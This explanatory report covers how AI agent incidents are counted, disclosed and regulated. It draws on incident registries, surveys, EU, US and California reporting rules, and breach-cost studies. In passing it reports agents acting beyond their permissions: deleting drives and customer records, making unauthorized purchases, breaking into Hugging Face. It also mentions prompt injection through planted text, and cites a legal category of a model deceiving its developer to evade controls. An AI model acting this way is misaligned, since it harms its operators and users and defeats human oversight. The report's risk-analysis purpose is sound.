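The AI Incident Database covers harm from every kind of AI, and its incident numbers have passed 1,800. Editors attach news reports to each incident and name the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use) and the harmed parties. The number of reports per incident mostly reflects press interest. A spying campaign in which Chinese state-linked attackers used Claude Code has 34 reports, while the wiping of a user's entire drive by Google's Antigravity coding tool has two.

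The incidents also differ enormously in size. OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorized purchase of $31.43, while hackers reportedly used an internal AI tool in a $6.34 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Each counts as one incident. Spread over 1,800 incidents, the Binance figure alone would add about $3.5 million to the average loss, so the average is almost useless for estimating the loss in a typical case.

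The OECD's monitor groups news articles automatically and includes hazards as well as harm, which is partly why the Hugging Face intrusion has four entries there. Kumar and colleagues compared both registers with their own and found that neither requires editors to record how independently an agent acted, which tools it had or whether a safeguard held, though the AI Incident Database has optional labels for some of these details. A team that wants to find every deletion that no human approved would have to read the articles, which may not include that information. Ezell and colleagues point out that incident reporting based on public data leaves out sensitive evidence such as a model's reasoning or an agent's browser history.

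### How the Agent Incident Registry works

Kumar and colleagues designed the Agent Incident Registry to record these details. Its 487 records, drawn from 602 candidates, cover events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. According to Enkrypt AI, the curators gathered leads by type of source, such as court filings or vulnerability lists, rather than by type of attack. This made them less likely to find only the attacks they were looking for.

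Every record needs at least one source that the curators could open and a sentence quoted from it. Kumar and colleagues have high confidence in 457 records and medium confidence in the other 30, which rely on secondary reports. They exclude another 52 leads from all statistics because they could not open a source for them. A quotation proves that somebody made a claim, but the claim may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues, for example, had to correct 30% of the records in their collection.

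One curator assigned or approved the original labels, and a second person reviewed all 487 records. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so nobody has measured how often two people would independently choose the same ones.

The registry sorts records by how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody observed an attack, attempt or misuse in the wild | 110 | 92 |
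| An agent or other AI system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Somebody found a vulnerability and disclosed it responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records in the first two rows but in only five of the 285 records in the last two. In one of those five, researchers found 11,908 leaked credentials that still worked, and the affected vendors had to replace or cancel them.

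### Why 24% is not a risk rate

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. This percentage describes only these records and does not show how likely an agent is to cause harm or what share of all agent incidents cause harm.

A risk rate divides harmful events by exposure, such as the number of sessions or tool calls, but the registry doesn't record exposure. Analysts can only divide harmful records by all published records, and people rarely publish reports of sessions in which nothing went wrong or a safeguard worked.

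The 24% also depends on how much researchers publish. Of the 336 records, 94 are attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 78 of those (83%) involved harm. The remaining 242 are disclosures and demonstrations, of which three (1%) did. The overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by the number of records in each group:

(94/336 × 83%) + (242/336 × 1%) ≈ 24%

If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 81 of 436, or 19%, even though agents would be no safer.

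A few prolific publishers strongly affect the share of records that involve realized harm. One security research site, Embrace the Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40% (67 of 166). Leaving out productive researchers is as arbitrary as including them, so 40% is not necessarily a better estimate.

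The usual 95% interval around the 24% runs from 20% to 29%, but it is calculated as if every record were independent. When Kumar and colleagues allowed for similarities between records from the same source, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%. Both intervals describe uncertainty within this collection, so they can't be used as a range for the risk at a company.

### Comparisons the registry can't support

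The registry's figures on autonomy could mislead a company deciding whether to require approval for agents' actions, because they look like strong evidence for requiring it. Harm occurred in 8% of records about assistants, 8% of those about agents that needed approval, 24% of those about semi-autonomous agents, and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones.

Much of the difference comes from how the cases became public. Only seven of the 83 assistant records came from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, compared with 33 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. Within those two classes, harm occurred at similar rates, in six of the seven assistant records and 30 of the 33 fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every autonomy group had the same mix of classes. They became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in order from assistants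 to fully autonomous systems.

Approval may still prevent much harm. The registry can't show whether it does, because only two of the records about approval-gated agents came from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker. It also can't show which other safeguards work, because for 390 of the 487 records the sources don't describe how a safeguard performed.

Year-to-year comparisons are also difficult because a rise in records may reflect more agents, more researchers or more press attention, and the 2026 total only runs to early September. The curators searched in English, so they may have missed cases reported only in other languages.

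The registry is even less useful for estimating the size of losses. Too few sources reported a financial loss for Kumar and colleagues to analyse the amounts. A company can use individual cases to list the kinds of costs an incident might cause, but it can't use the registry to estimate a typical loss.

Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. Their paper names the employer as Anaconda, but the registry's public site belongs to Enkrypt AI. Such a company benefits when agents look dangerous, although the registry separates real harm from demonstrations, which makes it less alarming than most lists. Kumar and colleagues plan a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not yet operating when they completed the dataset.

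The registry is most useful for finding gaps in a company's tests. Kumar and colleagues used it to check InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every case, an attacker hides instructions in material that a tool returns, and the cases cover three of the registry's 12 types of system. An agent could pass every test and still delete customer records because a data field was blank. Even without an incident rate, the example company can read the records of failures that involved no attacker and check whether its own agents could fail in the same way.

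### How companies disclose incidents

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger that the security company Manifold compiled from public reports. As of 30 October 2026, the ledger contained 59 incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days.

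That period includes any time before the company noticed the problem, so it doesn't show how long companies knowingly kept quiet. The true median is probably longer than 70 days because slower disclosures from summer 2026 are still missing from the ledger. An incident that began on 1 August, for example, could be included only if the company disclosed it within 90 days.

Disclosures also leave out much of what an investigator needs. Only 24% (about 14 incidents) fully explained the root cause, and only 12% (about seven) gave the exact model and version. Overall, Manifold found that companies had not fully revealed 92% of the core details about an agent's setup, such as its system prompt and reasoning settings.

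The missing causes probably matter more to other companies than the missing model names. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, the choice of model made little difference except in prompt injections, so a report on a prompt injection should still name the model.

Manifold also has a commercial interest here. It sells software that monitors what agents do on employees' machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Manifold raises $8M to secure autonomous AI agents on enterprise endpoints* (2026). Its finding that companies disclose little is still plausible, because most of them face no rule on what to include. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that public vulnerability notices would be a decent but imperfect model. He added that a company may need to warn its software's users before telling everyone else.

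### Who has to report an incident

Six sets of rules could require a report of an agent incident. They apply to different organizations and start from different events.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | Death or another serious harm that the Act lists | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
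| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Providers of the most advanced models that signed the code, to the AI Office | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 to 15 days | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency services office | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | January 2026 |
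| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | A similar list of safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organization responsible for the personal data, to a data protection authority | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | May 2018 |
| US securities rule | Companies with publicly traded shares, to investors | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement | December 2023 |

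These deadlines can't be compared directly with Manifold's 70 days. Most of them begin when an organization learns of an incident, and most of the reports are not public.

#### The EU AI Act

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
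- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, to report incidents. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

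The provider also has to investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team that rushes to fix the agent could break this rule, so it should save the configuration and traces first.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but providers effectively have no high-risk systems to report on yet. The amendments published on EUR-Lex postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, along with the main duties for such systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, also lists incident reporting among the delayed duties for high-risk systems.

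Some systems may be exempt from the duty even after those dates. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without anyone having to report its serious incidents. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

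The amendments also change who receives some reports. When the same company or group makes both the model and the high-risk system built on it, the provider will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office then passes the information to the national authority, so adding the two authorities' totals would count such an incident twice.

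The EU's preparations for reporting serious AI incidents are incomplete. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but the final guidance had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the new schedule in summer 2026. By then, only a handful of countries had told the Commission which authority would be their main contact.

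#### The code for general-purpose models

The delay doesn't affect providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendments for a broad pause. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Providers can show how they will comply by signing the code of practice, which Pustozerova and colleagues describe as the most detailed EU instrument on incident reporting.

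Under the code, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model. It has ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign still has a legal duty to report.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

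Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office can also learn of problems without a report from the provider. The provider's staff and contractors can report anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain if they suspect its provider has broken the rules. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

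#### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest AI companies reach. Its critical safety incidents are:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident
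- death or injury because the developer lost control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

An incident in which an agent deletes a customer's database falls far below this threshold. One in which an agent breaks into another company and steals data may not meet it either, unless somebody is hurt or the damage is enormous.

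New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Both laws were written with disasters in mind, so a company will learn little from the reports about the ordinary losses it expects from its own agents.

#### Personal data and investors

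Data protection law covers far more companies, because it applies to anyone who handles personal data. Under the GDPR, a breach includes accidental loss or destruction, so it can be a breach when an agent deletes personal data, even without an attacker. The organization must tell the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

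The Commission has proposed requiring reports only for high-risk breaches and extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* noted in summer 2026 that these changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation. If they become law, the number of reports will probably fall even if the number of breaches does not.

US state breach laws mostly apply when someone obtains particular kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, without permission. They generally don't cover a deletion like the one at PocketOS, because nobody took the data.

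The securities rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, is the only one of the six that sends reports directly to the public. A company must disclose any cybersecurity incident that a reasonable investor would consider important, and describe its nature, scope, timing and material effects on the business. The Commission said accidents can count, such as when a company exposes customer data by mistake. It is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that does damage within its permissions, because the definition requires an "unauthorized" event.

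### Incidents that nobody has to report

The table applies these rules to five kinds of event. The answers are approximate, since they depend on where a company operates and what data it holds.

| Event | Probable duty to report |
|---|---|
| The example company's agent deletes 650 customer records, and staff restore them within two days | None, though the GDPR would require an internal record if it applies |
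| An agent at a private company deletes product designs that contain no personal data | None |
| An attacker hijacks a listed company's agent and steals $20,000 | None to investors, because the amount is too small to matter to them |
| Researchers show that an assistant could leak emails, but nobody finds a victim | None under Article 73 |
| A developer's model breaks into another company during a test | The developer may have to tell the AI Office, and the victim has its own duties if personal data leaked |

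The fourth row describes cases like EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, a compromised agent is not reportable under Article 73 until it causes a kind of harm the Act lists. An attacker could control an agent for months and read everything it reads without causing a reportable incident. If the attacker saw personal data, the GDPR might require a report, but that report would concern the data and might not mention an agent.

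A company that only uses an agent has few duties under the AI laws. If the agent is part of a high-risk system, the AI Act will require the company to tell the provider about a serious incident, but most office and coding agents are unlikely to be high-risk. The model's provider may have a duty to report an incident but not know that it happened. At PocketOS, for example, the agent ran in Cursor on a model from Anthropic and deleted data held by Railway. The founder brought the facts together in a public post that no rule required him to write.

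The example company most needs to know how often agents at ordinary companies cause losses of perhaps a few thousand to a few hundred thousand dollars, but the gaps exclude these incidents. Such losses are too small to be reported under the frontier-model laws and usually too small to be disclosed to investors, and many involve no leaked personal data. If the total a regulator eventually publishes under one of these laws is low, that will not mean agents rarely cause losses.

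### Confidential reporting on the aviation model

Aviation authorities collect reports of small errors so they can correct problems before a crash. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for pilots and other staff since the 1970s, and it removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use a report to punish the person who filed it, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reports promptly. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

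Europe combines voluntary and mandatory reporting. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires authorities to remove identifying details and follows a principle called just culture, under which people are punished for gross negligence or deliberate harm but not for honest mistakes. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the regulation as proof that a duty to report can coexist with protection for those who report, and they suggest a similar approach for the AI Act.

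A scheme like this could have helped other companies after the example company's deletions. The company's team would have reported that a change in access rights made a database return blank fields instead of an error, and that an agent then matched customers by shared phone numbers. The scheme's staff would have warned other companies that use similar agents, without naming the company or saying how much the loss cost. Those companies could have checked for the same fault the next day.

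Lawyers may still advise a company not to report, because a regulator's promise not to impose penalties doesn't stop customers from suing. A detailed report could help those customers prove that the company knew its agent had too much access, and an insurer might use it to dispute the company's insurance claim. Confidentiality helps only if the law keeps the reports out of court, but then people with a genuine case may lose evidence they need. One compromise would protect the report itself but leave the company's original logs available to a court.

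The other main objection is that a full trace can reveal trade secrets, such as a company's prompts, its customers and how its systems fit together. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, as it has with checks on biological weapons. They also describe an attack in which someone causes an incident at a company to force it to reveal secrets in a mandatory report.

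Removing names may not be enough to protect the company. If only one report describes an agent that manages car rentals, competitors can guess who filed it. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing free text with broad categories, each with enough reports to hide any one company. But broad categories can omit useful details. If the report were listed only as "Agent deleted data", the car rental company would be hard to identify, but readers wouldn't learn to check for blank fields. Publishing only totals isn't completely safe either, since an attacker could submit fake reports and use them to work out what a competitor had filed.

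It is probably best to give each audience a different level of detail. Investigators could see the full trace under a duty of confidentiality, other companies could receive a short technical warning, and the public could see totals. California has adopted part of this approach in SB 53, which exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires the state to publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027.

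Even a well-run reporting scheme would not automatically produce an incident rate. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA's programme warns against using its reports to estimate how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common. Filing is voluntary, and the reports don't include flights where nothing went wrong.

A scheme for agents could do better if every member also reported its exposure. Suppose 200 companies join, each runs 20,000 agent sessions a year, and eight of them report one loss each. The members ran 4 million sessions, so the rate is one loss per 500,000 sessions. If only the eight companies with losses report their session counts, the total is 160,000 and the rate appears to be one per 20,000, which is 25 times too high. The 192 companies without losses would therefore have to file too, and look hard enough for incidents to know they had none.

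## Reading surveys and annual breach reports

Unlike registers, surveys can include companies that had no incident, because every respondent has to answer whether one happened. In surveys published in 2026, the share of respondents who reported an agent incident in the past year ranged from 47% to 95%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in what counted as an incident.

### What respondents could call an incident

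The Cloud Security Alliance published two very different figures, five days apart, for the share of respondents reporting an AI agent security incident. The first was 47%, in its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), from a survey paid for by Zenity. The second was 65%, from a survey paid for by Token Security. Both companies sell agent security products. Both surveys questioned IT and security professionals online, and the 18-point gap is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. The wording may explain some of it. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes incidents involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", while the description of the Zenity result mentions only agents.

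In surveys by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, the share of companies reporting an incident fell from 88% in February to 52% in November. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) quotes the earlier question, which asked whether companies had "experienced or suspected" an incident. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) describes the later result without mentioning suspicions. If Gravitee dropped "suspected" from the question, that could account for much of the fall. The mix of countries doesn't explain it, because both samples were two-thirds American and one-third British, according to IT Brief UK's breakdown of the earlier one.

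In the November survey, more respondents had revoked an agent's access during a live incident (58%) than had experienced an incident in the past year (52%). Some of the revocations may have happened more than a year ago, or respondents may have understood "incident" differently in the two questions.

In a third survey, conducted for Cequence Security, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) asked whether an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorized access. TechInformed reports that 65% of respondents said yes (29% reported a measurable impact and 36% a near miss). The Cloud Security Alliance's figure is also 65%, but the match is a coincidence because that figure supposedly excludes near misses.

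| Survey | Respondents and date | What they could count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Security incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | Security incident involving an agent | 47% |
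| Gravitee, first survey | 750 technology executives, US and UK, December 2025 | Security or data privacy incident related to an agent, experienced or suspected | 88% |
| Gravitee, third survey | 900 technology leaders, US and UK, October 2026 | Security or privacy incident related to an agent | 52% |
| ServiceNow, UK | Security leaders, number not given; published October 2026 | Security incident related to an agent | 88% |
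| ServiceNow, India | 500 security leaders; published November 2026 | Security incident related to an agent | 92% |
| Trellix | 600 security chiefs, August and September 2026 | Insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system | 95% |
| EMA, for Cequence | 202 IT and security decision-makers; published August 2026 | Agent acting outside its scope, including near misses; no time limit given | 65% |

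Only the third row uses wording quoted from a questionnaire. The others rely on descriptions by sponsors or journalists, and neither ITPro nor the news agency PTI gives ServiceNow's question. All the sponsors sell security or management software, so they benefit from high figures. That is a reason to check how broad each question was, though it doesn't make the answers false.

Trellix's 95% figure covers any insider incident linked to an agent, however minor. Pogorelec reports that 78% of Trellix's respondents define insider risk broadly enough to include AI agents and machine identities. In DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), only 19% of organizations classified agents as equivalent to human insiders. The same event could therefore count as an insider incident at one company and not at another.

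The share can also easily come close to 100% when companies have many incidents. If each insider incident had a 28% chance of involving an autonomous system, in line with the Trellix average, a company with 11 insider incidents a year would have a 97% chance of at least one involving such a system. DTEX puts the average at 25 insider incidents a year, so 95% is plausible even if most insider incidents have nothing to do with agents.

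### From a share of companies to a yearly rate

A survey that reports the share of companies with at least one incident counts a company with five incidents the same as a company with one. Estimating the number of incidents from that share requires an assumption about how often they repeat. The simplest assumption is that every company has the same constant rate and that one incident doesn't make another more or less likely.

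Suppose the rate is one incident a year. If each month has a 1 in 12 chance of an incident, the chance of a year without any is (11/12)¹², or 35%. With days instead of months, it is 37%. As the periods get shorter, the chance approaches e^(−1), or 36.8%. For a yearly rate r, the chance of no incident is e^(−r), so the share p of companies with at least one is 1 − e^(−r). Solving for the rate gives:

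r = −ln(1 − p)

| Share of companies with an incident | Incidents per company per year |
|---|---|
| 47% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 52% | 0.73 |
| 65% | 1.05 |
| 88% | 2.12 |
| 92% | 2.53 |
| 95% | 3.00 |

The same difference in percentage changes the rate more when the percentages are high. Going from 92% to 95% adds about as much to the rate as going from 47% to 67%. The formula can't convert EMA's 65% into a yearly rate because that figure has no stated time period.

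The assumption of equal rates is almost certainly wrong. Suppose 35% of companies never have an incident and the other 65% have ten a year each. A survey would find that 65% had at least one, but the average would be 6.5 incidents per company, not 1.05. In general, the formula underestimates the average when companies' rates differ. It can also overestimate it. If every affected company fixed the problem after its first incident and had no more that year, the average would be 0.65.

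The rates in the table also include incidents that caused no financial loss. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey where 65% of respondents had an incident, 35% reported financial losses. The 35% is probably a share of the companies with incidents, because the same list gives 61% for data exposure. If these were shares of all respondents, nearly every company with an incident would have had data exposed. Taking the 35% as a share of companies with incidents, about 23% of all respondents had an incident that cost them money (65% × 35%). The formula then gives 0.26 costly incidents a year, or about one every four years, compared with about one incident of any kind every year.

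Even this figure may be too high. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that no respondent had an incident without a material impact, which would be surprising across about 270 affected companies. Either respondents reported only the incidents that hurt them, or the answer choices encouraged them to name an impact.

### Why averaging the surveys doesn't help

Averaging the results would mix suspicions, confirmed incidents and insider cases into a figure that describes none of them. Even if the questions were identical, the estimated incident rate would depend on whether the shares were averaged before or after being converted to rates. The average of 47% and 95% is 71%, which converts to 1.24 incidents a year. Converting each share before averaging gives 1.82.

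The companies also run very different numbers of agents. Gravitee's first survey and ServiceNow's UK survey both found 88%, or 2.12 incidents per company per year. Gravitee's companies had an average of 36.9 agents each, according to CSO Online, or about one incident a year for every 17 agents. In the ServiceNow survey, 38% of companies ran 1,000 agents or more. At 2.12 incidents a year, a company with 1,000 agents would have about one incident for every 470 agents.

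For the example company's 120 agents, the first rate would give about seven incidents a year, and the second would give one every four years. Neither is a good forecast, because agents differ in what they can access and incidents may not rise in proportion to the number of agents. A company shouldn't copy a headline figure like 88% into its own risk model, because the same figure can produce estimates that differ by a factor of 27.

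### What Verizon's breach report covers

Annual breach reports draw on actual cases rather than survey answers from a broad sample of companies. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyses more than 31,000 security incidents, including more than 22,000 breaches, from November 2024 to October 2025. Nearly a hundred contributors, including forensic investigators, law enforcement agencies and insurance brokers, supplied data. Verizon added cases from its own investigations and from public disclosures.

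A company that quietly restores its own database will probably not appear in this data. The mix of cases also depends on how Verizon collects them. Accidental errors made up 8% of cases in the 2026 edition, down from 25% two years earlier. Verizon has expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware and public extortion campaigns, which adds attacks by outsiders and reduces the share of errors even if the number of errors stays the same. The report doesn't count companies without incidents, so readers can't use it to calculate an incident rate per company.

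The key findings in Verizon's annual breach report cover attackers who use generative AI and employees who put company data into unapproved AI services, but they include no figure for harm done by a company's own agents. Verizon's coding scheme, VERIS, makes such events hard to find. Coders record who was behind an event and choose from seven kinds of action: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. None is specific to AI agents, so coders have to choose the closest fit.

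| Event | Closest VERIS action | Incident or breach? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes customer records by mistake | Error | Incident only |
| An agent emails a customer list to the wrong outside address | Error | Breach |
| An agent uses a token it found to do something nobody requested | Misuse or error, depending on the coder | Breach only if an unauthorized party receives data |
| An attacker hijacks an agent with planted text | Hacking | Breach only if an unauthorized party receives data |
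| An intruder uses their own agent to break in | Hacking | Breach only if an unauthorized party receives data |

Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. A breach also requires confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorized party. The PocketOS deletion would therefore be an incident but not a breach, and most of Verizon's headline figures are about breaches.

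AI agents also don't fit neatly into VERIS's actor categories, which separate outsiders from insiders such as employees. A coder would probably name the employee who set up the agent, which would hide the agent's role in the incident. A company that uses VERIS can solve this by adding two fields from the example company's coding sheet, one for whether the agent acted and one for whether there was an attacker. It can then compare its cases with Verizon's and still find every agent incident in its own records.

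### What IBM's cost study covers

For IBM's study, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 companies that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach cost $4.99 million, according to IBM (2026). Because the study includes only companies that had a breach, it can't show how likely a breach is. It also leaves out small losses that companies don't regard as breaches, which matters when anyone uses the average in a loss estimate.

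IBM found that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", a 56% increase over the year before, which implies that the share rose from roughly 16% to 25%. In most of these breaches, the attackers used the AI, for deepfake impersonation or malware, so a company could suffer one without running any agents.

More than 20% of the organizations in IBM's summary reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Some of these breaches could have involved hijacked agents, but the summary doesn't separate agents from other AI systems. It also gives no figure for damage that a company's own agent causes without an attacker, such as deleting a database, so a company would need another source to estimate the frequency or cost of those incidents.

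The summaries also use the figure of $6 million for two different things. IBM's press release gives it as the average cost of an AI-enabled breach. *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), IBM's web page for the study, gives it as the average cost of a model inversion attack, in which someone uses a model's outputs to recover its training data. Both may be correct, but neither is the cost of an incident caused by a company's own agent.

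### How figures change meaning

Verizon's most quoted finding is that 31% of breaches began with an exploited software vulnerability. The report calculates this from about 20,000 breaches, excluding those caused by error or misuse, the two categories that would contain most damage by a company's own agents. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), applies the 31% to "all breaches" and adds the words "in an AI world". The report measured how attackers got in, whether or not they used AI, but the added words could lead a hurried reader to conclude that AI helped with 31% of breaches.

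The same release also changed the meaning of another figure. According to the report, 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not", up from 15% a year earlier. According to the release, the use of *unapproved* AI tripled to 45%, but the report's figure also includes employees who use only their company's approved assistant.

Later accounts can also describe incidents that involved agents as incidents that agents caused. Infosecurity Magazine described the Cloud Security Alliance's 65% as incidents that happened because of the use of agents. But an incident may involve an agent that did nothing wrong, such as when a thief steals a password that the agent also uses. Gravitee made a similar change to its own result. It first reported incidents that companies had "experienced or suspected" (Gravitee, 2026). A month later, its *AI agents blamed for security incidents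 at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) described incidents "caused by autonomous systems", apparently using the same survey of 750 executives.

Gravitee's claim that 1.5 million agents are at risk of "going rogue" is a projection. Gravitee multiplied an average of 36.9 agents per business by about 85,000 large US and UK businesses to get 3.1 million, then took the 47% that it said nobody actively monitored or secured. An unmonitored agent may work well, so the 1.5 million is an estimate of how many agents lack oversight, not how many fail.

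In the EMA survey, 29% of all 202 respondents, or about 59 companies, reported a measurable impact. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* gave this as 29% of the 65% whose agents had exceeded their scope, which would be only about 38 companies. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) presented the near misses as separate from the 65%, which already includes them. Adding them again would bring the total to about 100%, but a third of respondents knew of no such action.

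A larger change appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's release on the Zenity survey. In that survey, 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their permissions, and 8% said agents never did. Zenity's chief executive then called these violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". That figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never", even people who saw a violation once or didn't know.

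National figures in headlines can come from very few respondents. Khaleej Times' *UAE firms lose $2.88m a year to insider security incidents* (2026) reports an average from the Trellix survey, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة جديدة* notes that the survey had only 40 respondents in the United Arab Emirates. The average covers those who had an incident and supplied cost data, so it may be based on fewer than 40 responses. In an average of 40 companies, a single $40 million loss adds $1 million.

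Old figures can also look new. Gravitee (2026) republished its February announcement in July without mentioning that the survey took place in December 2025. IBM's figure of $670,000 for the extra cost of a breach at companies with a lot of unapproved AI comes from its 2025 edition, and neither the press release nor the web page for the 2026 edition repeats it. The figure is the difference between two groups of companies, so it doesn't prove that unapproved AI caused the extra cost.

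### A checklist for any incident figure

A company can use these questions before it puts a published figure into a risk estimate:

- **What counted?** Look for the exact question, and check whether it included suspicions, near misses or harmless events.
- **Whose AI was it?** An attacker's AI, an employee's chatbot and the company's own agent create different risks.
- **What is the percentage a share of?** It could be all companies, companies with an incident, or breaches of one kind.
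- **What period does it cover?** Use the date of the events or the survey, not the date of the press release.
- **How did the cases get in?** A study of breached companies can't show how often breaches happen.
- **How many agents did the companies run?** Without this, the figure can't be adjusted to a company with more or fewer.
- **Who paid, and who wrote the questions?** If the sponsor did both, look for a similar survey with a different sponsor.

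## Estimating how often losses will occur

The example company's security team now has a year of its own records and has found two incidents in which an agent cost the company money with no attacker involved. In one, an agent deleted 650 customer records over two nights, which the team counts as a single incident. In the other, an agent overwrote current prices with old ones. The team wants to know how many such losses to expect next year.

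The team's count of two losses gives only a rough estimate of the yearly rate, because the team may have missed some losses and a count this small depends heavily on luck. Even if the true rate were exactly two a year, about one year in seven would have no losses and about one in seven would have four or more.

### The FAIR model

Many security teams estimate cyber risk with Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) splits risk into loss frequency and loss size. It then splits the frequency:

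loss frequency = attempts per year × chance that an attempt causes a loss

In FAIR, a threat event is an attempt, and susceptibility is the chance that it leads to a loss. Suppose a company's agents read planted instructions 50 times a year, and one in 100 of those readings leads to a loss. The loss frequency is then 0.5 a year, or one loss every two years on average.

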